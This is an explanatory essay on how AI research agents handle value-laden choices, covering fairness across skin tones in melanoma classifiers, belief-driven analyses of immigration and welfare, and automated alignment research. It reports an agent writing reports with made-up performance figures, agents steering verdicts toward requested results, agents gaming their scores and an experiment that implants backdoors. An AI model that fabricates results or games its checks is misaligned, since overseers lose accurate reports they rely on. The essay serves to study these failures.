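AIDE did not consider skin tone when asked to be fair towards it. All 14 pipelines from the first two instructions left out skin tone, so comparing the runs would not have revealed the omission. MLZero responded to the request for fairness, but its reweighting balanced malignant and benign images, which is a different problem from fairness across skin tones.

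More detailed instructions changed the code but did not make the models fairer. Every agent-built pipeline had an AUC at least 0.10 below the dermatologists'. Three pipelines written by human experts, trained on the same image collection or cleaned versions of it, also had higher AUCs than the agents' pipelines, and smaller gaps. The experts weighed overall AUC against the gap to choose when to stop training, and the fairest of their three pipelines also removed duplicate and noisy images.

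Because of a bug, some early AIDE runs finished without executing any pipeline, but the agent still wrote final reports with made-up performance figures. Richter and colleagues had to patch the software before they could test it.

### Failing to notice a choice and failing to carry it out

Given the plain request, AIDE never compared the model's performance across skin tones, so the dermatologist could not tell from its output that the model might work worse for some patients. When the most detailed instruction suggested methods, AIDE made the comparison every time and tried to close the gap, but it lacked the skill to do so.

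It often did this by giving images of rarer skin tones more weight. If a tenth of the images showed dark skin, each of them might count nine times as much as an image of light skin. Mistakes on those images then matter more during training, but the model gets no new information about what melanoma looks like on dark skin. Richter and colleagues found that AUC for the darkest skin was often close to chance, and the extra weight did not fix that.

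If the report gives figures for each group, the dermatologist can see that a model is close to guessing on dark skin and refuse to use it on those patients, or at all. A model built from the plain request could be just as bad, but the dermatologist would have no particular reason to check.

When the instruction named the metric, four of AIDE's seven pipelines still failed to monitor and pursue it correctly. This is a third kind of failure, because the dermatologist had already chosen the metric. AIDE didn't need to recognize that choice as a value judgment, only to follow the instruction, and it failed to do so.

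### Applying the test to the metric

The experts' pipelines did better than the agents' on both AUC and the gap, so preferring them doesn't require a value judgment. But during its own search, an agent may not find a version that is best on both. If it keeps whichever version scores highest overall, it may favor common skin tones over rarer ones. The clinic's agent did the same with accents, but here an error may mean a missed cancer.

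The dermatologist who made the plain request approved a classifier but no rule for choosing among classifiers. A dermatologist who added "Be fair towards skin tone" left the definition of fairness to the agent, and arguably authorized it to choose one. AIDE's code, however, contained no definition of fairness.

Naming the metric settles much more, though not everything. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin. Lowering its AUC on light skin to 0.72 would shrink the gap from 0.10 to 0.02 and help nobody. The words "without compromising overall model performance" rule this out. It is less clear whether they rule out a model with 0.78 on light skin and 0.75 on dark skin. If most patients have light skin, overall performance would probably fall a little, and the instruction doesn't define how large a fall counts as compromising it.

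Someone also has to decide how many skin-tone groups to compare. Splitting a group in two can never reduce the largest difference in accuracy, because one half will be at or above the old average and the other at or below it. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports accuracy gaps of 5.1, 6.7 and 8.1 points for three models when skin tones are divided into three groups. With six groups, the same models had gaps of 11.5, 10.3 and 11.2 points, so the model that previously had the smallest gap now had the largest. An agent that reports only the gap leaves out how many groups it chose to compare.

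### Whether to use the skin-tone column

Richter and colleagues fault AIDE for building pipelines that ignored skin tone, but other researchers have criticized language models for using protected characteristics. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write prediction code for tasks such as credit scoring and predicting reoffending. The models used attributes such as race, sex and age as inputs in about 88% of cases, while usually dropping irrelevant ones such as favorite color. Bui and colleagues treat this as bias because it violates "fairness through unawareness", the principle that algorithms should not base decisions on protected characteristics.

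By that principle, AIDE's pipelines were fair and many of MLZero's were not. Nothing suggests that AIDE was applying the principle, since it also ignored the column when nobody had mentioned fairness. Still, a request to "be fair" could lead one competent programmer to delete the column and another to build the whole evaluation around it.

Unawareness, or leaving out sensitive attributes such as race, is a weak guarantee of fairness in medicine. The hospital software excluded race and still favored White patients. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that the remaining data can carry the same bias. For example, a parole algorithm that leaves out ethnic origin but counts previous offenses can still reflect biased policing.

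Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate using sensitive data to check results from using it to make predictions. Bui and colleagues accept that auditing and reducing bias can justify using sensitive data. Comparing a finished model's accuracy across skin tones doesn't change any patient's score, so an agent that has the skin-tone column can do it without asking. Making skin tone an input can change scores. It might help the model interpret a photograph, or the model might learn that cancer is rarer in people with dark skin and miss cases. Tests can show which happens. If the input helps some patients and harms others, the choice is value-laden, and the dermatologist in the study approved neither using the column as an input nor leaving it out.

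### Tests of newer models

Richter and colleagues call their study exploratory. It covers one task, with seven runs per instruction, and the agents ran on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, OpenAI models from spring 2025. Newer models write much better code, so the low AUCs may already be out of date. Better coding does not necessarily make them better at noticing choices, and two other studies from 2026 bear on that question.

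Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, by asking for code in a single reply rather than letting an agent work through the task. One of their three settings used synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The task was to predict costs to choose patients for a care program. Some patients were already in the program, which may have changed their costs. A cost model trained on everyone therefore predicts what patients cost under past enrollment decisions, but the hospital needs to know what they would cost without the program. The simplest fix is to train only on patients who were not enrolled.

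Without further guidance, only 3 of 150 replies from the five newest models fixed this problem in the code. Another 60 mentioned it but did not fix it, and 25 of those stated that the model did not estimate what costs would be without the program. When the request explained in plain language how the program might affect patients and how the hospital would use the predictions, 149 of 150 replies handled it correctly.

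These models clearly had the skill. Most replies to the bare request did not mention the problem, and most of those that did still followed the request literally. The low success rate may exaggerate the harm, as fewer than 1% of the records came from enrolled patients. The choice is also mainly technical, because the purpose of the predictions determines the right method. But the 25 replies with an explicit warning at least gave the user a chance to object, which AIDE's pipelines did not.

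Zhang and Coston specified cost as the outcome to predict, so they did not test whether a model would replace it with a better measure of need. In a preliminary check of four earlier models, 10 of 120 replies connected low costs with unequal access to care. The researchers had disguised the data and were checking whether the models still recognized it, so these replies may reflect memory of the famous study. They are weak evidence that a model would spot a similar problem in an unfamiliar hospital's data.

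Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, tested a full agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that develops medical image models for clinicians. The agent first turns the clinician's request into a specification that lists the main metric and the errors the clinician most wants to avoid. The clinician can correct this specification before development starts. One clinician knew that patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain by the time of the X-ray, so a model can learn to recognize the drain instead of the disease. The agent built a drain detector and used it to retrain the model. A measure of the model's dependence on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07, and its AUC on images without drains from a hospital in Nagoya rose from 0.701 to 0.898.

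This agent could carry out a demanding request similar to the one AIDE failed at, but a clinician had to raise the issue. Its skin-lesion tasks do not show whether it would have considered skin tone unprompted, because the main results are not broken down by skin tone. One request, which set no limit on false alarms, was to tell melanoma from harmless moles and "not miss a single case". Zhao and colleagues report that the final model caught 91% of melanomas at a setting that wrongly flags 20% of the moles.

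A specification also helps only if its reasoning is sound. The collapsed-lung model's default threshold favors avoiding false alarms, and the model misses about 40% of cases. In the user guide it wrote, the agent justifies this threshold by stating that a missed case is more harmful than a false alarm, which is a reason to choose a threshold that misses fewer cases. A clinician who reads the guide can at least see that the threshold conflicts with the reason given for it.

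## Immigration and welfare: opposite conclusions from the same data

Social scientists often can't check a result the way a dermatologist can check a classifier's output against confirmed diagnoses. If a ministry asks an agent whether immigration weakens public support for the welfare state, no later event is likely to show that the agent's answer was wrong. Competent researchers have studied this question using the same survey and reached opposite conclusions.

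### Seventy-one teams with one dataset

In a many-analyst study, the organizers give many independent teams the same data and the same question, then compare the answers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts a well-known example. Twenty-nine teams examined whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

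Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke organized a larger study, in which teams tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for the government providing things like jobs or health care. The teams used the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries about such policies. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no general effect, then designed its own test. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

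The hypothesis leaves many choices open, even though it sounds specific. The survey covers six kinds of support: jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment benefits, housing and reducing income differences. A team can analyze them separately or average them. It can measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad (a stock) or as net arrivals over some period (a flow). It also has to choose countries, survey years and a statistical model.

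Before the teams started, the organizers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In their first report, in 2022, the organizers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in results. Borjas and Breznau reanalyzed the data and disagreed. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. After they adjusted for academic discipline, experience and team size, the difference between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085.

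They argue that the 2022 analysis missed this because it compared teams while holding their research designs constant. Two teams with opposite views that run the same model on the same data will get the same number. A researcher's views can affect the result only through the choice of model, so holding the model constant removes the effect the analysis was meant to detect.

They calculate that five design decisions account for about two-thirds of the difference, including whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow and whether to combine the survey questions into one score. That share may be too high. They defined the expected result of each combination of decisions as the average estimate of the models that used it. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected results, so the expected results for those combinations were just averages of these teams'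 own estimates.

The finding is also disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They found an effect in 88% of 883 alternative models, using a fairly loose standard of significance. Auspurg and Brüderl, whom the commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes at length, found no effect in 81 of their 84 alternative models.

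So two groups of experts analyzed the same dataset and reached opposite conclusions about whether researchers' ideology influences their findings. The evidence that it did is fairly weak, because the unadjusted differences were small and only 9 of the 71 teams were anti-immigration. There is much stronger evidence that defensible analyses of these data can produce conflicting results.

### Giving agents opposite beliefs

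Borjas and Breznau could not see how each team arrived at its model, because the teams kept no record of what they had tried and dropped. Agents can log every step. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used this to observe how a belief might work its way into a result. (The "garden of forking paths" is Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's phrase for the many points where a researcher could have analyzed the data differently.)

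They chose four questions on which published research disagrees. One was the immigration question. The others were how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two short paragraphs expressing opposing beliefs. One immigration paragraph described a scientist who wants much tougher laws and thinks the evidence generally shows that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other described a scientist who wants looser laws and thinks immigration may even increase support for social programs. Both ended with the same request to analyze the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result.

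Twenty agents received each belief, for a total of 160 agents. They ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each agent worked through 10 rounds, fitting 10 statistical models per round, and could see the results of all earlier rounds. It then picked one of its 100 models to submit as its final report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

An estimate of 0.01 in the immigration task means that support for welfare provision rises by one percentage point when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average final estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 0.020. The corresponding gap among 42 human teams from the earlier study was 0.028, so the agents' gap was about 72% as large. This comparison is approximate because Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, not by their views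 on immigration law. The 0.020 gap is still large for this question, given that the median estimate across 4,392 models that agents fitted to the same data was −0.0017.

The agents disagreed even more about how strong the evidence was. Strength is commonly measured by the Z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about -2 usually count as significant. The gap in Z-statistics between the two groups was 5.7 for agents and 0.6 for human teams. A ministry that received reports from both kinds of agent would probably see two contradictory findings, both stated confidently.

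Miao and colleagues then randomly shuffled the immigration figures across combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link between immigration and attitudes. Agents with opposite beliefs still reported opposite effects, with a gap of 0.008. Since there was no longer a real effect to find, this gap must have come from how the agents analyzed the data.

### Exploration and selection

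In round 1, the two groups' average estimates were nearly the same on all four questions. The gap grew over the following rounds as the agents tried different kinds of model, and grew again when each agent chose its final model. Miao and colleagues attribute the first increase to exploration and the second to selection. As a hypothetical example, if the gap were 0 in round 1, 6 in round 10 and 10 among the final reports, exploration would account for 6 and selection for 4. In the study, both contributed substantially on every question.

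Models that measured immigration as a stock tended to give negative estimates, while those that measured it as a flow tended to give positive ones. The odds of using flow were 2.2 times as high for models from pro-immigration agents as for models from anti-immigration agents. The agents did not need to fabricate anything, because the dataset included both measures and the instructions encouraged them to try different ones.

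In another example from their written reasoning, two agents with opposite beliefs each ran a simple regression that pooled all the countries and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded that more immigration consistently went with less support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed the pattern to differences between countries and decided to add country fixed effects, which remove stable national differences so that the estimate relies only on changes within each country.

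Many statisticians would agree with the pro-immigration agent's decision to add country fixed effects, because countries differ in many ways besides immigration. Adding them also wasn't a reliable way to get the answer the agent expected, since they made a positive estimate somewhat less likely across the full set of models. The problem is that the two agents applied different standards to the same result, with the pro-immigration agent looking for a flaw in an estimate it didn't welcome and the other agent accepting it.

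### What reviewers could see

Miao and colleagues checked whether bad work explained the agents' opposite conclusions. They used a reviewer built on a different company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to screen each analysis for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Of 160 reports, 137 passed, at similar rates for both beliefs, and the gaps above come only from those 137. People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields also judged 40 of the analyses, three people to each, without knowing that an agent had produced them. Of these 40 analyses, 31 passed with at least two of their three reviewers.

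The pass rates make it hard to attribute the gap to incompetence. They don't measure the quality of the agents' first attempts, though, because these reviewers often disagreed with one another and an AI had already audited the analyses and repaired some of their statistics.

The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model's outcome, measure of immigration, sample, controls and statistical method, but nothing about the other 99 models. They also had reasonable instructions not to treat the choice of a different measure or sample as a mistake. A reviewer who follows that rule can approve one model that uses flows and another that uses stocks, with no way to notice that each agent picked the model that suited its belief.

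Deciding in advance exactly what the agents should estimate did not eliminate the gap between the two beliefs. In a further test, Miao and colleagues required every agent to estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined welfare score. A gap remained, presumably because the agents could still choose the countries, years, controls and statistical model.

### Stating a belief and asking for a result

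Bertran and colleagues found much less effect from belief alone. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and an American election survey used to study television news and political views. They fixed the quantity to estimate for each dataset and varied how the request described the hypothesis.

Some agents received a neutral request, some were told that they personally suspected the hypothesis was false, and some were told that they were already convinced it was true. The share of runs that judged the hypothesis supported differed only modestly between the skeptical and the convinced agents.

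Two further versions asked the agent to look for support for the hypothesis. The milder one told it to search exhaustively through possible models and present the most supportive defensible one as its main result. The stronger one added, in capital letters, that the agent must maximize the evidence for the hypothesis and that the user did not care how. The share of supportive verdicts was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the stronger version than with the skeptical one, depending on the dataset.

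An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the models the agent tried and dropped. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the first three framings, and 53% and 57% under the two that asked for support. Leaving out the rejected runs narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

When a user tells an agent to search for support for a view, the user knows about that choice, but the report misleads people who read it without seeing the request. The stronger version of the request even told the agent to keep the purpose of the exercise out of its report. The choice is hidden from the user when they mention an opinion in passing and get an analysis that leans towards it. On this evidence, such a remark has a small effect.

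### The rule that turns estimates into a verdict

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same immigration question to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent completed 20 runs with no added framing, 20 with a prompt saying it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and 20 with an instruction to try defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Every run ended with a verdict, and the table shows in how many of each 20 runs the agent declared the hypothesis supported.

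| | No added framing | Belief stated | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The stated belief barely changed the average standardized estimate, which was −0.008 without it and −0.007 with it for both agents. Supportive verdicts rose slightly, but chance could explain the increases. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the belief changed the agents' methods, with Claude Code including more countries and Codex more often adding fixed effects for country and year. But none of these individual shifts was statistically detectable, so they may be ordinary variation between runs.

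When instructed to select supporting results, Claude Code drew different conclusions from much the same numbers. The share of its verdicts reporting support rose from 10% to 90%, while the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

It could do this because someone has to choose a rule for deciding whether a set of estimates supports a hypothesis. Suppose five of six estimates are negative but only two are statistically significant. The hypothesis is unsupported if the rule requires four significant negative estimates, but supported if the rule requires only that most estimates be negative. One Claude Code run adopted the second kind of rule after seeing its results, and declared the hypothesis supported because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the expected direction.

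Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code mostly avoided stating a rule and only occasionally loosened one. Their counts support this only in part. Under the new instruction, the number of plans with an explicit rule fell from 11 to 8, too small a drop to explain 16 extra supportive verdicts. Eighteen of the 20 runs declared support, so at least 10 of the 12 without a rule and at least 6 of the 8 with one must have done so. With no added framing, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support. A better clue is how often the conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, which fell from 10 of the original 20 to 2 of 20 under the new instruction. Writing down a rule in advance seems to help little if the agent can ignore it when it writes the conclusion.

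People's conclusions also depend on more than their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues note that in the original study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions.

### Why the studies disagree about belief

Miao and colleagues found that a paragraph describing a belief was enough to produce opposite results, while Alizadeh and colleagues found that a sentence stating one changed almost nothing, even though both studied the same question with similar data. The main reason is probably the timing of the agents' choices, since a belief seems to matter most once an agent knows which choices lead to which answers. Alizadeh and colleagues required a written plan before any analysis, and told the agent to carry it out as written and not to tune the results. Miao's agents designed each round after seeing the results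 of the last one, and were told to recall their perspective at the start of each round. In round 1, before they had seen any results, their beliefs also made almost no difference.

The studies also differed in design. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the results of all the models each agent ran, so they would not detect an agent that ran the same models as the others but favored one of them. They required agents to cover all six kinds of welfare support, which kept agents from dropping an inconvenient one. Their agents also knew from the start that an earlier study had found no general effect. They compared agents that had an anti-immigration belief with agents that had none, whereas Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap.

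The small effect of belief in Bertran's experiment is harder to explain, since those agents could look at results before choosing a main estimate. The fixed target can't be the whole reason, because the gap between Miao's agents remained when they had one too. Bertran's agents did not have to produce 100 models, so they may have had fewer to choose from. The convinced agents in Bertran's experiment were also asked to be transparent about how strong the support was, while Miao's agents were told to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible. A yes-or-no verdict can also stay the same when the underlying estimate changes.

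The three teams also used different language models, and none varied all these features one at a time. Repeating Miao's experiment with a binding plan before round 1 would be a good test of the timing explanation.

### Which of these choices depend on values

Whether to add country fixed effects is uncertain but not value-laden. People who disagree about it disagree about how to separate the effect of immigration from other differences between countries, and better data could in principle settle the matter without anyone deciding whose interests count for more. The same goes for most choices about standard errors and controls. A belief can still influence such a choice, as it seems to have done with the pro-immigration agent. In Ward's terms, values may have caused the choice, but they aren't needed to justify it.

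The beliefs in these experiments included expectations as well as values. The coffee, social media and gut bacteria paragraphs mainly stated what the scientist expected to find. The immigration paragraphs combined an expectation with a view about the law, and the two need not go together. A reader of *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* commented that some libertarians favor immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programs, so a negative estimate would please them. We can't tell from the experiment whether the agents leaned towards the result they supposedly wanted or the one they supposedly expected.

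The choice of welfare programs is more plausibly value-laden, because statistics can't determine how much weight each program deserves. Suppose immigration raises support for pensions by two points and lowers support for unemployment benefits by two. An agent that reports only the average, which is zero, will say that immigration has no effect. That may satisfy someone interested in the welfare state as a whole, but not someone who represents the unemployed.

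Choosing countries can raise a similar question. Alizadeh and colleagues asked for a focus on "advanced welfare-state democracies", so the agents had to decide which countries qualified. Several Eastern European countries were included in 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's, compared with 25% of the sampled human teams. If the Polish government relied on such a report, it might not realize that the analysis had probably left out Poland.

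The choice between stock and flow is closer to a plain ambiguity. A ministry that sets the number of admissions each year probably wants to know about flows, and one concerned with the effects of a large settled immigrant population wants to know about stocks. The agent can't tell from the data which one the principal wants, but a single question would settle it. That question is worth asking because the two measures tend to give opposite answers.

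The rule for the verdict is value-laden because, as Rudner argued with his examples of drugs and belt buckles, how much evidence to require depends on how serious a mistake would be. A government may restrict immigration needlessly if it wrongly believes that immigration erodes support for welfare, or be unprepared when voters turn against its programs if it wrongly believes that it doesn't. The agent's principal can judge better than the agent which of these mistakes is worse.

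Reporting only one of 100 models hides all of these choices. Miao's agents had to do so because their instructions required exactly one. An agent without that restriction could report that most of its models gave small negative estimates, that models using flows gave positive ones more often, and that its conclusion depends on which measure the ministry cares about.

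## Automated alignment research: scores set by people and scores set by agents

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, can't check in advance whether a model will misbehave once it is in use. They have to rely on proxies, such as behavior in tests, signals from inside the model or experiments on weaker and safer models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls drawing conclusions about alignment from these proxies a fuzzy task, meaning one where success is hard to specify and reasonable experts may disagree. In a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, anyone competent can check the answer.

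People can define an alignment research problem clearly for an agent by giving it a score to raise, or they can let the agent decide what would count as evidence. Researchers tried both in 2026. The agents made their most measurable progress on scores that people had set, but those people had already made most of the decisions that depend on values.

### One score for weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model stands in for the people and teaches a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it. The agents had to raise a score called "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

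PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions. The student is the strong model trained on the weak teacher's answers, and the fully supervised student is the same model trained on the correct answers instead. If the teacher gets 60% right and the fully supervised student gets 80%, a student that gets 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. In the example, those scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

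The agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked, so in effect they tuned their methods on the test questions. Results on other tasks are better evidence, and these were mixed. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

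Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect they adapted it poorly. In this one trial, a high PGR on two small models did not lead to a clear gain on a large one.

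People had chosen the models, the datasets, the test questions and the score. Many of these choices were technical, such as using models small enough to train in under two hours. The choice of problem also involved a value judgment. Anthropic says that it deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems aren't as neat. Another lab might have put the same effort into a messier problem that it considered more urgent. The labels matter too, because a student with a PGR of 1 judges replies as well as a model trained on the labels in existing datasets, and so inherits any preferences reflected in those labels.

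The researchers made these choices and published them, so the choices count as approved under the test for hidden choices. The agents chose only the methods, and they did better with less guidance. A fixed workflow hurt their results, while giving each agent a different vague starting point helped.

### Ten alignment failures and one "safety gap"

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended this approach in August to ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small open model and saw how the result scored on three to five public benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

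share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Anthropic calls this mean the percentage of the "safety gap" closed. It ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which here means exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.

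Twenty-eight human safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

People made several decisions before the agents started, and the percentage depends on all of them.

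| Decision | What people chose | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which failures to study | Ten that are widely studied and plausible in a deployed model | Political bias, and failures too new or rare to have a benchmark |
| Which benchmarks to use | For social bias, tests of how a model writes about people of different genders and races | Bias by age, religion or disability |
| How to combine them | The geometric mean | Any credit for a method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks |
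| Which capabilities must not fall | General knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Every other ability |

The choice of mean can change which method wins. The benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into helping with something harmful, cover three kinds of attack. Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on them, and another closes 50% on each. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 63% against 50%, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 50% against 43%. A company that expects determined attackers to try everything would want the second method. If nearly all real attacks were of the first two kinds, the first method would prevent more harm. Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it rewards improvement on every benchmark. The clinic could have made a similar choice by judging speech recognizers on how well they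 worked for the worse-served group.

There is good evidence that the agents did more than fit their benchmarks. The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also did better in almost all audits with Petri, a tool that invents scenarios and converses with a model to draw out bad behavior, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Runs that optimized a single benchmark did not generalize, so using several was a sound technical decision.

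The measures did not always agree, however. In an extra run on sycophancy that accepted only novel methods, the winning method did at least as well as earlier methods on the agents' score but worse under Petri. Whether the agents' score or Petri better reflects sycophancy is a question of construct validity, and raising either score further wouldn't answer it.

### How much a safer model may lose

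Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general capabilities. A method failed this check only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of the three capability tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the intervals were wide, and a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to fail.

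For all ten failures, the winning method lowered the score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any single drop could be due to chance, but drops in all ten cases probably are not. The method for reward hacking, the study's biggest success, also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

Whether a safer model is worth a 10-point loss in following instructions depends on who will use it and for what, so the threshold is value-laden. But nobody seems to have decided that a loss of 11 to 13 points was acceptable. That range follows from the number of questions, which the researchers set partly so that the check would run in minutes on one GPU. A confidence interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many questions would have roughly halved the largest loss that could pass.

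Chen and colleagues report these drops in an appendix and explain that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. Anthropic writes in its shorter summary that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", so someone who reads only the summary won't know there was a trade-off.

The check also didn't fully cover the problem it was meant to catch. Anthropic explains that safety training might make models refuse tasks more often, but a model that refuses harmless questions because they sound dangerous could still pass tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers did add a check for needless refusals. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

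The same rule affected the comparison with people. The only human idea for power seeking closed 23% of the gap but failed the capability check, so it scored zero. A principal who cared much more about power seeking than about general capability might have kept it.

Anthropic acknowledges many of the study's limits. The failures studied were narrow, some failures have no benchmark, and accepted methods may have harmed abilities nobody measured. Petri is only a proxy for real-world misbehavior, and the researchers did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), fits this evidence better.

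Agents in both Anthropic studies, and in the Arcadia runs below, sometimes gamed their scores.

### When the score stopped being useful

Arcadia Impact's alignment team also gave its agents scores, but these were not always reliable. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes the team's runs, in which four to six Claude agents share a task for about 16 hours. They produce a couple of hundred submissions, which a hidden test ranks on a leaderboard that all the agents can see.

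One task was to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input) that later training on random material would not remove. The test retrained each submitted model and measured whether its backdoor and general abilities had survived. The agents reached the top score almost immediately, so the score could no longer separate better methods from worse ones. They then built harder tests and used them to improve their methods until they found one that worked. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, much the same thing happened.

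The team considers this by far its most successful run. It thinks the agents were free to pursue the spirit of the task because they had no score left to raise. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single task, and the team judged the run's success rather than measuring it.

It also helped that the agents' choice was easy to defend, because a stronger attempt to remove the backdoor tests the same quality as a weaker one, and nobody has to decide whose interests matter more. Most vague goals have no such obvious way to make the test harder.

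The agents' work was still difficult to check because their descriptions became harder to understand as the run went on. One late submission, for example, had "completes the keying x meta 2x2" in its title. People can't meaningfully approve a new measure if agents describe it this way.

### Counting commits as evidence of influence

Another Arcadia task had no obvious measure of success. The team asked agents to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude has "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers adopt Claude's opinions about AI safety by talking to it. A language model scored the posts, and the team knew these scores were a noisy proxy for what it wanted.

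After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed except in wording and sentence order. The team ran the task again with a different Claude model, more time and no human intervention. In both runs, the agents examined Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, and found that one of its test suites was set up to use a Claude model. Without any suggestion from the team, they then calculated the percentage of the framework's commits (recorded code changes) that Claude had written and made this their main evidence.

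The share of commits shows that people use Claude to write code, but not that they have changed their minds. A survey could compare the opinions of researchers who use Claude heavily with those of researchers who rarely do, or follow the same people over time. The agents may have preferred commits because the records were public and easy to count, much as the car-loan company's data scientists used the credit scores they had.

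The calculation may well have been correct. An agent can work carefully on the wrong measure, as in Fei and colleagues' example of small British firms, where the agent even corrected its own assumption about the size of each group.

The claim that researchers are "parasitised" is also what Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, because a parasite harms its host. Someone has to decide whether researchers who adopt Claude's opinions are being harmed or are learning from a well-informed colleague. The agents' percentage can't settle that, and a reader who accepts it as evidence of parasitism has assumed harm without noticing.

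Two separate runs found the same evidence, but both used Claude models with nearly the same instructions, so the agreement may just reflect a shared tendency, like AIDE's tendency to ignore skin tone.

### Asking an agent what it is doing

Arcadia's team looks for such problems with what it calls check-ins. Partway through a run, the researchers branch off a copy of an agent's conversation and ask the copy what it is working on. Another model compares the stated goal and the agent's behavior with what the researchers intended, then scores the agent from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended outcome).

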